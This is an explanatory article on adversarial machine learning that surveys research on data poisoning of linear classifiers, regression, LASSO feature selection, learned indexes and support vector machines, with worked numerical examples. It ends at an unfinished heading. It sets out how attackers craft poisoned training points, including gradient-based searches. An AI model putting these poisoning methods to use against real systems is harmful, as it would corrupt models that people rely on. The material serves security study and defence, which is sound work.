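# Weaknesses built into common machine learning algorithms and how attackers exploit them

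## What does it mean for a weakness to belong to the learning algorithm?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine learning systems fail and how to build systems that resist attack. A machine learning system gets its rules from data. A spam filter, for example, learns which words indicate spam from thousands of messages that people have already sorted, not from a list someone wrote. This lets the filter keep up with new kinds of spam. It also gives spammers a way to attack the filter, because they write much of the mail it learns from and all of the spam it later has to catch.

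In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in general terms whether an attacker could disrupt a system by exploiting properties of the learning technique itself. Answering that question requires a fairly exact idea of what a learning technique does.

### From examples to a model

Supervised learning starts from a training set, a collection of examples each labeled with the right answer. For a spam filter, the examples are messages, and the label is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The designer describes each message by a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs. A learner is an algorithm that turns the training set into a model, which predicts labels for new messages.

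The simplest useful model is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts according to whether the total is positive or negative. If x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant, the prediction is the sign of w·x + b. For example, a spam filter might have only two features, the counts of "free" and "meeting", with weights 2 and −3 and a constant of −1. A message with "free" twice and no "meeting" scores 2×2 − 1 = 3, so the filter marks it as spam. A message with each word once scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and reaches the inbox.

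A loss function measures how bad a set of weights is by penalizing each wrong or uncertain prediction. Linear classifiers often use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y is the label. The message that scored 3 has a loss of 0 if it is spam. If it is legitimate, its loss is 1 + 3 = 4, and a higher score would increase the loss linearly. The learner picks the weights that minimize the average loss over the training set, usually with an added penalty that keeps the weights small.

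Designers judge a model by its test error, the share of new examples it gets wrong, because low loss on the training set doesn't guarantee that the model will work on other data. A lookup table that stores every training message with its label makes no mistakes on those messages but can't classify any others. The link between training loss and test error depends on the assumption that training data and future data come from the same source, in the same proportions, which statisticians call stationarity. As long as this holds, and the training set is large enough for the kind of model, a model that does well on past mail will probably do well on next week's. An attacker who controls some of the data can break the assumption by changing what the learner trains on or what the finished model receives.

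### Faulty code, open pipelines and learning rules

A spam filter can fail under attack because of a bug in its code, which has little to do with learning. *Summoning Demons*, a study of exploitable bugs in machine learning software, describes a memory error that lets an attacker overwrite the whole table of features, including the entries that come from other people's data. A programmer can fix such an error without changing the learning algorithm.

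The weakness may also lie in an open data pipeline, even if the code is sound. Many systems learn from whatever data outsiders send them, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that getting malicious examples into a training set can be as easy as creating a user account. The remedy in this case is to control who may contribute data.

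A weakness belongs to the learning algorithm when it remains after the programmers have removed every bug. The algorithm correctly minimises its loss on the training data, yet the resulting model serves the attacker. Attacks usually exploit both a weak learning rule and a pipeline that lets outsiders add training data. For example, if the pipeline lets an attacker slip thirty messages into a spam filter's training set, the learning rule determines whether the filter's accuracy falls by one percentage point or twenty.

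Security organisations have begun to treat such weaknesses as vulnerabilities. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published a notice about neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a network's loss in small steps. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the algorithm and named no vendor, because no vendor's product was at fault. It overstated the problem in its formal statement by claiming that an attacker can change the label of any input with an arbitrarily small alteration. This cannot be true of a model whose scores vary continuously, because an input well inside one class keeps its label under small enough alterations. But CERT/CC's classification of the problem seems correct. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) asked what would happen if flaws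 in learning algorithms received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Their definition of a vulnerability covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and it does not mention faulty code.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace such flaws in correct algorithms to the assumptions that every learner needs to make its task tractable. A linear classifier assumes that a straight boundary is adequate for the task, and many spam filters treat each word as separate evidence. Most learners also assume that the data distribution stays the same (stationarity) and that training examples are independent of one another. These assumptions let a learner work with less data, but an attacker can deliberately violate each one. A designer can switch to a learner with weaker assumptions, but it will generally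 be less efficient. This tradeoff is the main practical difference from a bug, which can be removed without losing anything useful.

### Three axes for sorting attacks

The Berkeley group classified attacks on learners along three axes in 2006. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues developed the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (2010), using examples from spam.

One axis, influence, is whether the attacker affects the training data or only the inputs to a finished model. The Berkeley terms are "causative" and "exploratory". The usual names today are poisoning, for adding or altering training data, and evasion, for altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The exploratory class is slightly wider than evasion, since it also includes probing a model for information. In a poisoning attack, a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might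 first mail out the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur, so if the filter trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the sales pitch may pass. In an evasion attack, the spammer leaves the training data alone and replaces telltale words with less common synonyms.

Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they cause. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the model, such as spam into an inbox. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system stops being useful. For example, a merchant might send spam full of ordinary business vocabulary to a rival, so that the rival's filter learns to discard customers' orders. Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, in which the attacker uses a filter's responses to infer something confidential about the mail that trained it. Unlike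 the other two, a privacy attack can succeed without the model making any mistakes.

The remaining axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate. An attack is targeted if a spammer needs the filter to fail on one particular advertisement, and more indiscriminate if any of a hundred variants will do. Barreno and colleagues stress that specificity is a spectrum. In later research on poisoning, "indiscriminate" has a narrower meaning. Koh and colleagues use it for an attack that raises the average test error on normal data.

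The three axes are independent, so every attack has a place on each one. The watch advertisement is a causative integrity attack, and it is also targeted if the spammer has only that text to send.

### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker may know the learning algorithm, the features and the training data, each to a different degree. Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The algorithm is the hardest of the three to hide because most systems use published methods. Features are often easy to guess, since nearly everyone who classifies text counts words. Training data are easier to protect, but a spammer who knows only the victim's language already knows a good deal about the victim's mail.

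An attacker's control over the data is also limited. In what Huang and colleagues call the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a small number of examples. A spammer, for instance, can write any message but can send only so many. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but each only slightly, as when someone adds traffic to a network whose total volume a detector records hour by hour. Some features are outside the attacker's control. The sender of an email decides its content but has little control over its route or arrival time. The attacker may not control the labels either. If staff carefully label the training set by hand, a spammer can contribute messages but can't choose their labels.

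Most experiments on poisoning nevertheless give the attacker almost everything. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, set the contest out in a form that is now typical:

1. A clean training set exists, drawn from the true distribution.
2. The attacker, who knows the clean data, the type of model, the loss function and the training procedure, adds poisoned examples.
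3. The victim trains on the combined set by minimising the loss.

The attacker still cannot add more poisoned examples than a fixed fraction of the clean set, and each one must belong to a constraint set, which contains the examples the attacker is able to submit. For images, this set might contain only those with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Koh and colleagues go further and let the attacker see the test set. They admit that real attackers may know less, but defend the choice as security by design, because a defender wants to withstand even an attacker who has this information. They also observe that some real attackers do know the test set because they choose it. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to approve everything from one website knows which pages matter. Barreno and colleagues give the more general reason that computer security practitioners prefer to overestimate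 an opponent when the facts are uncertain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this risks undue pessimism.

If a fully informed attack raises the error by ten points in such an experiment, a fully informed attacker can do at least that much damage, and a cleverer one might do more. The figure doesn't estimate what an ordinary spammer would achieve.

### When an attack counts as effective

Some damage is to be expected if part of the training data is bad, but an algorithm's weakness can make the damage disproportionate. Suya and colleagues call an indiscriminate attack effective if the error increase is larger than the poisoning rate, which means that the poisoned examples spoil more than their share of predictions. The error increase is the test error after the attack minus the test error before it, in percentage points. They calculate the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples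 divided by the number of clean ones, so 30 poisoned messages added to 1,000 clean ones make a rate of 3%. (As a share of the total, 3% would be 2.9%, and 20% would be under 17%.)

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports results for an attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the hinge. With a poisoning budget of 5%, the attack lowered mean accuracy by 1.4 points on the Biopsy dataset, 13.2 on Banknote and 26.0 on Spambase. By the standard above, with the same learner and the same budget, the attack was effective on Banknote and Spambase but failed on Biopsy.

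The yardstick is unreliable in some cases. On Smarket, another dataset in that study, the drop never exceeded 1.2 points, but the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time and had little accuracy to lose. The yardstick can also mislead when the starting error is low. If 3% poisoning raises a model's error from 1% to 4%, the attack does not qualify as effective, though the model now makes four times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues concede that the ratio of new error to old might matter more in security-critical uses. The yardstick also doesn't suit targeted attacks, which can succeed completely while average error hardly changes. Some researchers want a larger drop than the threshold requires. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes the ideal as an accuracy drop far larger than the poisoned fraction, and lists falling short of it among the limitations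 of its own attack.

### Why random noise is a weaker test

Real datasets contain many accidental errors, and learning algorithms often handle them well, but that doesn't mean they can withstand an attacker. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows why. Noise corrupts examples by chance, whereas a poisoner can corrupt only a limited number of examples but chooses which ones.

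Suppose that each label flips with probability η, where η is below one half. A model with true error R disagrees with a noisy label when the label is correct and the model is wrong, or when the label has flipped and the model is right. The rate of disagreement is therefore (1 − η)R + η(1 − R), which equals η + (1 − 2η)R. This grows with R, so the better of two models still has the lower rate. With 20% noise, a model with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a model with 15% true error disagrees with 29%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to six, so the learner needs more examples to detect it, about 2.8 times as many according to Diochnos's bound. With enough data, a learner that minimises disagreements still ends up with a good model.

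An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random noise. Diochnos constructs a case in which the inputs fall into groups and the model must give every member of a group the same label. If 5.1% of all labels are flipped at random, about 95 of every 100 labels in each group stay correct, and the learner, which follows the majority, makes no errors. An attacker flipping the same number of labels can instead pick groups that together hold 10% of the inputs and flip 51% of the labels inside them, which makes the majority in each of those groups wrong. The learner still follows the majority, as it should, and its error rises from zero to 10%, nearly twice the poisoning rate.

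An intermediate case locates the source of the attacker's power. If chance picks the examples and the adversary decides only whether to flip each one, the same number of training examples suffices as under purely random flips. So with labels alone, the harm comes from choosing where to strike. (An adversary who can rewrite the inputs as well is dangerous even at randomly chosen positions, and Kearns and Li proved a strict limit on how much of that any learner can tolerate.)

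Experiments fit this picture, although practical learners minimise a loss such as the hinge and lack the same guarantee. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, with 8,000 training images from each. With a fifth of the labels wrong, two kinds of linear classifier lost between 5 and 7 points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than 1. The error increase exceeded the flipping rate in only one of eighteen combinations of dataset, model and rate, where flipping 5% of the labels raised the error by 5.15 points. The excess is equivalent to three of the 2,000 test images. The study presents label flipping as an attack, but it chose the images at random, so its results give little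 evidence of how the forest would perform against an attacker who chose them deliberately. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) supports this caution, reporting that accuracy was significantly lower at small noise levels when the wrong labels fell on the examples whose true label was clearest.

Attackers can also coordinate the errors they introduce, unlike errors that occur independently. A common precaution is to discard training examples that lie far from all the others, which works well on stray mistakes. Koh and colleagues got past it by placing their poisoned points close together, so that none stood out.

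## Why can a few injected points overturn a linear model?

One bad point can move an average arbitrarily far. If someone adds a measurement at distance R from the average of n others, the average moves by R/(n + 1). With 99 genuine measurements, a false one at distance 100 moves the average by 1, and a false one at distance 1,000,000 moves it by 10,000. Collecting more genuine data reduces the effect of any given false value, but an attacker can compensate by choosing a more distant one.

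Statisticians measure this fragility by an estimate's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The average has a breakdown point of zero because one bad point is enough, however large the sample. The median, or middle value, has a breakdown point of one half. A false value of a million moves the median no further than one slightly above the largest genuine value, because either counts as just one more value on the high side.

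Linear models behave more like the average than the median. When a model consists only of a constant, least squares produces the average.

### How far poison moves a trained model

Influence is how much a trained model changes when one training example is added, removed or edited. An attacker could measure it by retraining the model for every possible change, but this is slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) state it for a whole batch of poisoned examples in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*.

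Let ε be the poison's share of the total training set, and let θ stand for all the model's weights together. The learner minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ),

where each term on the right contains the average loss on one part of the data. Before the attack, the learner had settled at θ₀, where the gradient (the slope) of the clean loss is zero. After the attack it settles where the gradient of the mixture is zero. Close to θ₀, the gradient of the clean loss is approximately H(θ − θ₀). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Setting the gradient of the mixture to zero, and ignoring terms in ε² and higher powers, gives

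θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g, where g = ∇L_poison(θ₀) − ∇L_clean(θ₀).

The shift is proportional to ε, so twice as much of the same poison moves the model about twice as far. The clean gradient is zero at θ₀, so the gradient difference g is just the poison's gradient there. It points in the direction that raises the poison's loss fastest, and the minus sign reverses it, so the model moves towards fitting the poison. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The model hardly shifts in directions where the clean data vary a lot, because moving the weights that way soon raises the clean loss, but the same push moves it a long way where the clean data vary little. For example, when a word almost never occurs in a filter's clean mail, a few poisoned messages can largely determine that word's weight.

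The formula gives the same result for the average. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the Hessian is 1, and a false value that lies R above the average has a gradient of −R. One point among n + 1 has ε = 1/(n + 1), so the shift is R/(n + 1).

Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The actual changes in the test image's loss closely matched the predicted ones. But removing one image in 55,000 is a tiny change, and the formula is less reliable when poison makes up a fifth of the data.

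Halder and colleagues also calculate how much the shift increases the loss on clean data. For smooth losses and a fixed kind of poison, the increase grows with ε² rather than ε, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. A small share of poison should therefore be nearly harmless unless g is very large, but with the usual loss functions an attacker can often make it so.

### Why a misfitted point keeps pulling

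Each training example pulls on the weights with a force equal to the gradient of its loss. The table gives the size of this pull for four losses, where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector x. It omits the constant.

| Loss | Penalty on one example | Size of its pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½(w·x − y)² | prediction error × ‖x‖ |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) | rises towards ‖x‖ as the fit gets worse |
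| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y w·x) | ‖x‖ until the point is safely on the right side, then 0 |
| 0-1 | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 0 except at the boundary, where the penalty jumps |

Least squares is the most exposed, because a point's pull on the model grows with both its prediction error and the size of its features. With the logistic and hinge losses, the pull stops growing with the error once a point is badly wrong, but it still grows with the size of the features. Koh and Liang note that the logistic loss gives more influence to points with high training loss, so outliers can dominate the model.

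The three losses share this fault because they are convex, meaning their curves never bend downwards. Once a convex loss starts rising as the fit gets worse, it must keep rising at least as steeply, so a point's pull can't weaken, however absurd the point is. Designers choose convex losses because they have no false minima, which lets the learner reliably find the best weights.

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes. Each point adds at most one, so a learner can misclassify a few absurd points and still fit the rest. But the count stays constant as the weights change, except where it jumps, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard in general, meaning no fast method is likely to work in every case. Losses that level off for very bad points, and estimators that trim such points, are compromises between limiting any one point's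 influence and making the model practical to train.

### Three points against a hundred

A small example shows how much damage the pull can do. The clean data are 50 points at x = 1 with label +1 and 50 at x = −1 with label −1. The model predicts the sign of wx, where w is its only weight, with no constant term and no penalty on large weights. Any positive w classifies all the clean points correctly, and their hinge loss reaches zero at w = 1.

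An attacker adds k points at x = −u, all with label +1. The total loss becomes

100 × max(0, 1 − w) + k × max(0, 1 + uw).

Between w = −1/u and w = 1, raising w by a small amount d lowers the clean points' loss by 100d and raises the poisoned points' loss by kud. If ku is below 100, the total loss is lowest at w = 1, and the classifier gets every clean point right. If ku is above 100, the total loss is lowest at w = −1/u, which is negative, so the classifier gets every clean point wrong.

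Three injected points at u = 34 are enough, because 3 × 34 = 102, which exceeds the 100 clean points. If w stays at 1, each injected point has a loss of 35, for a total of 105. If w moves to −1/34, the injected points have zero loss and the clean points have a loss of about 1.03 each, for a total of 102.9. The learner correctly chooses the w with the lower total loss. Injected points equal to 3% of the clean set therefore raise the error from zero to 100%. The attacker would need 101 points at u = 1, or at any u if the learner minimised the 0-1 loss.

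Penalizing the square of the weight doesn't prevent the reversal, because the penalty's slope is zero at w = 0, so the best weight still changes sign when ku passes 100. Adding a constant to the model does reduce the damage. With the same three points, the best model then has a weight of zero and labels everything +1, which is wrong for half of the clean points.

The attack in this example depends on the product of k and u, so limiting the size of features protects the model as much as limiting the number of poisoned points. Halving the largest allowed u doubles the number of points the attacker needs. With no limit on u, a single point with u above 100 is enough, and the classifier is as fragile as the average.

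A filter that discarded extreme values would easily catch a point at 34 when all the others lie at 1 or −1, but size is harder to limit when there are many features. Suppose a spam filter records only whether each of 10,000 words occurs, so no feature exceeds 1. A message containing 100 of the words has a feature vector of length 10, but one containing all of them has a vector of length 100 and can pull the model ten times as hard. Datasets differ in how far the constraint set extends beyond the clean data, which partly explains why some are easier to poison than others.

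### Poisoned regression

Regression models predict a number, such as a price or a dose, instead of a class. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression. The researchers attacked ordinary least squares and three variants that penalise large weights: ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. The data covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. All features and outcomes, including those in the attacker's injected points, had to lie between 0 and 1.

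The attack uses the influence formula repeatedly:

1. Copy some clean points at random and change their outcomes to the opposite end of the range.
2. Train the model on the clean and poisoned points together.
3. Use the inverse Hessian to calculate how moving each poisoned point would change the weights, and from this how it would change the error on clean data.
4. Move each point in the direction that raises the error, keep it inside the allowed range, and return to step 2 until the error stops rising.

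*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that attacks on support vector machines use the inverse Hessian in much the same way. The method is less dependable for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* calls influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge.

Jagielski and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 4% to 20% of the total training set. In the worst case, the mean squared error on test data rose to 155.7 times its clean value. For LASSO on house prices, one version of the attack produced a mean squared error of 0.369 with 12% poison, which means predictions were typically off by about 0.6 on a scale where prices lie between 0 and 1. In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed LASSO's predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients, and 8% poison changed it by 75% for half of them.

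These figures are for an attacker who knew the training data and the learning algorithm, but poison built from a substitute dataset usually worked about as well. The researchers also designed a crude attack that needs only the average and spread of the data, plus some queries to the model. It draws random points with similar statistics, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme outcome the model fits worse. This attack was usually only somewhat weaker than the full attack and took a fraction of a second, while the full attack could take several minutes. Its success supports the lesson of the three-point example, since most of its power comes from pushing every value to the limit.

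Poisoned points at the limits are relatively easy to notice. Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. In most of their tests, it kept the error within 1% of its clean level. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) responded in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* with an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. It uses more poisoned points and places each one closer to the clean data. Each point has less effect, but the effects add up, just as a larger k can make up for a smaller u in the example. The researchers argue that using many poisoned points is realistic when the data come from sensors, because one flaw may let an attacker take over many devices of the same make.

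The researchers tested four datasets, with poison making up as much as 45% of the total training set. The stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but most defences against them made the error worse than using no defence. If enough poison has already shifted the line, clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a defence that discards the worst-fitting points removes clean data. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison even when given the exact number of poisoned points. The results on real data probably understate how well the defences work at low poisoning rates, because the researchers set those that need a fixed number of rejections to discard 40% of all points. With 5% poison, most of the discarded points had to be clean.

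### When one point changes the others' labels

Some databases use regression to find records. A learned index stores keys, such as customer numbers, in sorted order and trains a model to predict each key's position in the list. The system then searches around the predicted position, so a larger error slows the lookup. Many of these indexes fit straight lines by least squares to short stretches of the list.

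Such a line has a weakness that ordinary regression lacks. Inserting a key moves every larger key one place up the list, so a single poisoned point also changes the outcomes of many clean ones. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) illustrates this with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The best single addition for an attacker is 12, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.30. The poisoned key sits in the middle of a cluster, so it isn't an outlier, but it makes that part of the list more crowded than a straight line can follow.

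Sato and colleagues proved that the most damaging single key always lies next to a legitimate one, so defences that look for unusual values have nothing to find. In their experiments, adding poisoned keys equal to 4% of the clean ones raised the mean squared error by up to ten times. Even adding 20% made lookups at most 1.6 times slower, because the search takes only a few more steps when the prediction is much further off. The same number of randomly chosen keys had almost no effect.

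The attacker can use only unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, so the damage has an upper limit. The researchers found a fast way to calculate it. In 6,000 trials, a simple attack that adds one key at a time always reached at least 80% of that limit. A database operator could use the limit to decide how many new keys to accept before checking the index. However, it applies only to a single line, and a full index combines many lines in layers.

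### Poisoning the choice of features

Poisoned data can also change which features a model uses. LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This selects the features whose weights are not zero. Engineers like this because the model is smaller and easier to read.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, each trained to detect malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. Each training set had 300 files and each test set had 5,000, and they averaged results over five runs. They capped every count at 20, noting that without a cap an attacker could add keywords freely and influence training arbitrarily.

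Adding 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the total, raised LASSO's test error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. This is serious damage, but the attack doesn't count as effective by Suya and colleagues' standard, because error rose by 18 points while the poisoned files amounted to 25% of the clean set.

The effect on feature selection was much more disproportionate. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features chosen with and without poison, using an index that equals 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight features for two random lists of 30 from 114 keywords. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index fell almost to zero, so its list matched the one it would have chosen from clean data hardly better than a random list would. The results were similar when the attacker had only substitute data.

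LASSO selects features by setting some weights to exactly zero, which makes it useful but also vulnerable. A small change to the training data can move a weight to or from zero, which removes a feature from the model or adds one. Ridge regression spreads its weight over many features, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this reduces the impact of each training point. They also note that feature selection is typically unstable even without an attacker, so a change in the selected features does not by itself prove that an attack did much harm.

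Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiment does not show that much control. The attack aimed to raise the error, and it disrupted the list of selected features without steering it towards particular ones. Steering would be more useful to someone who wanted to evade the detector later, because the attacker could favour keywords that are easy to change in a malicious file. The researchers describe such an attack but did not test it.

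## How can one training point sharply raise an SVM's error?

The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) count it among the most popular classifiers for detecting malware, intrusions and spam. Like other learners with a convex loss, an SVM can't ignore a badly misfitted point. A weakness specific to SVMs is that only some of the training points determine the boundary, and an attacker can easily add one that does.

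### The widest margin

If one straight boundary separates two classes, many others usually do too. The SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points, because a boundary with a wide margin tends to work better on new data. By convention, the weights w are scaled so that the nearest points score exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

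Real classes overlap, so the usual SVM lets points violate the margin at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

The parameter C sets how heavily an SVM penalizes training points that violate the margin. A large C makes the SVM fit nearly every training point, even if the margin becomes narrow, while a small C keeps the margin wide and allows more violations.

The best weights are always a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Each α lies between 0 and C, and the α's of the two classes have equal totals. The value of α sorts the training points into three kinds:

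- Reserve points lie beyond the margin on the right side. They have α = 0.
- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, with α usually between 0 and C.
- Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. They have α = C.

Reserve points add nothing to the sum, so deleting one doesn't change the boundary. Moving one doesn't change it either, as long as the point stays outside the margin.

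For example, take positive points at 1, 2 and 3 and negative points at −1, −2 and −3, with C = 1. The SVM finds w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0. The points at 1 and −1 are the only support vectors. An attacker now adds a point at 3 with the label −1. It lies deep in the positive class, where the old model gives it a score of 3 and a hinge loss of 4. Retraining gives w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, with these α's:

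| Training point | Label | α before | α after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| 1 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 8/9 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (poisoned) | −1 | none | 1 |

The boundary has moved from 0 to ½, so the model misclassifies new positive examples that fall between 0 and ½. A mislabelled point this deep in the other class violates the margin of any sensible boundary, so it becomes an error support vector with the largest possible α. The α's of the two classes must have equal sums, so α's in the positive class rise too, and the point at 2 changes from a reserve point to a support vector.

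If the attacker puts the poisoned point at 9 or beyond, the SVM's best solution is w = 0 and b = −1, which labels everything −1 and gets half of the clean points wrong. C limits the poisoned point's α to 1, but the point adds α times x to the sum that defines w, and nothing limits x.

### Curved boundaries

SVMs can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The score of an input x becomes

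f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b,

so each support vector pushes the scores of similar inputs towards its own label. The linear kernel is the ordinary product x·x′ and gives back the straight boundary. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Using a kernel amounts to converting every input into a new, often much longer list of features and drawing a flat boundary there. The learner never has to write out that list, because training and prediction use only the kernel values.

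### Searching for the most harmful point

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how an attacker can find a harmful point step by step. Their attacker fixes the false label y_c and looks for the input x_c that most increases the hinge loss on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples that the SVM doesn't train on:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)).

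The sum runs over the validation examples, and f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the poisoned point. The attack uses the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes because the number of mistakes has no useful gradient.

The hard part is that f depends on x_c through the whole of training. But a trained SVM satisfies exact conditions. Every margin support vector scores exactly +1 or −1, whichever is its label, and the α's of the two classes balance. Suppose the poisoned point moves very slightly, and no training point changes from one kind to another. Reserve points keep α = 0 and error support vectors keep α = C, including the poisoned point if it is one of them. Only b and the α's of the margin support vectors can adjust, and they must adjust so that the conditions still hold. Writing d for a small change, this gives

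Σⱼ yⱼ k(x_s, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db + C y_c dk(x_s, x_c) = 0 for each margin support vector x_s,

Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0,

where j runs over the margin support vectors. With ten of them, there are eleven linear equations and eleven unknowns, so the attacker can normally calculate how the SVM will respond without retraining it. The change in the validation loss is then

dL = −Σ_k y_k [Σⱼ yⱼ k(x_k, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db + C y_c dk(x_k, x_c)],

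where k runs over the validation examples whose hinge loss is above zero. The last term in the brackets is the direct effect of moving the poisoned point, and the others are the SVM's adjustment to it. The calculation does the same job as the inverse Hessian in the influence formula, but the only equations to solve are those for the margin support vectors.

The attack is otherwise much like the one on regression. The attacker copies a clean point from the class they want to harm, flips its label, and moves the copy in small steps until L stops rising. The steps must be small because the prediction fails when a training point changes kind. The starting point must also lie deep enough in the other class. If the copy becomes a reserve point, its α falls to zero, so moving it no longer affects the SVM and the search gets stuck.

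The position of the poisoned point enters these equations only through dk, the change in its kernel values, so the method works with any differentiable kernel. It also produces an actual input, such as an image. Earlier attacks on nonlinear classifiers could construct points only in the kernel's feature space, and an attacker has no practical way to submit those points.

The kernel also determines how far the attack moves the point. With a linear kernel, a step in a given direction changes the kernel values by the same amount however far out the point already is, so the damage has no upper limit. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to restrict the point to a bounded region. On a small two-dimensional dataset with 25 training points per class, the attack on a linear SVM moved the point to a corner of the allowed square. With a Gaussian kernel, the change fades as the point moves away from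 the data, and the point ended up inside the square.

### One image among a hundred

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images and C = 1, and the attacker had 500 validation images. The 784 features were pixel values between 0 and 1, which limited how large the poisoned point's values could be.

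In the runs shown, one poisoned image (a poisoning rate of 1%) raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search caused most of the increase, since the starting image with its flipped label raised the error far less. As the attack proceeded, the image came to resemble the digit named by its false label. For instance, the lower part of a 7 straightened towards a 1, and a 9 became rounder at the bottom, like an 8.

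These cases favour the attacker because each is the best of five attempts from different starting images, as the 2014 chapter by Biggio, Corona and colleagues explains. When the researchers averaged over many runs without such restarts, an attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. That is still effective by Suya and colleagues' standard, but it takes several images rather than one. The results also varied widely between runs, which the researchers put down to the small datasets.

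A training set of 100 images exaggerates what one point can do. With so few images of 784 pixels each, there must be many directions in which the clean data hardly vary. According to the influence formula, poison moves a model furthest in those directions. Attacks on full-size datasets need many more points and don't always succeed.

The attacker in this experiment also knew the training set exactly. A real attacker might collect similar data and attack a substitute model, but the researchers left that test to later work. They consider the need to control labels an important practical limitation, since a spam filter, for example, may take its labels from its users. The attack is also easier with images, because any list of pixel values is an image, while it is harder to write an email whose features match a calculated list.

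### What a bounded kernel limits

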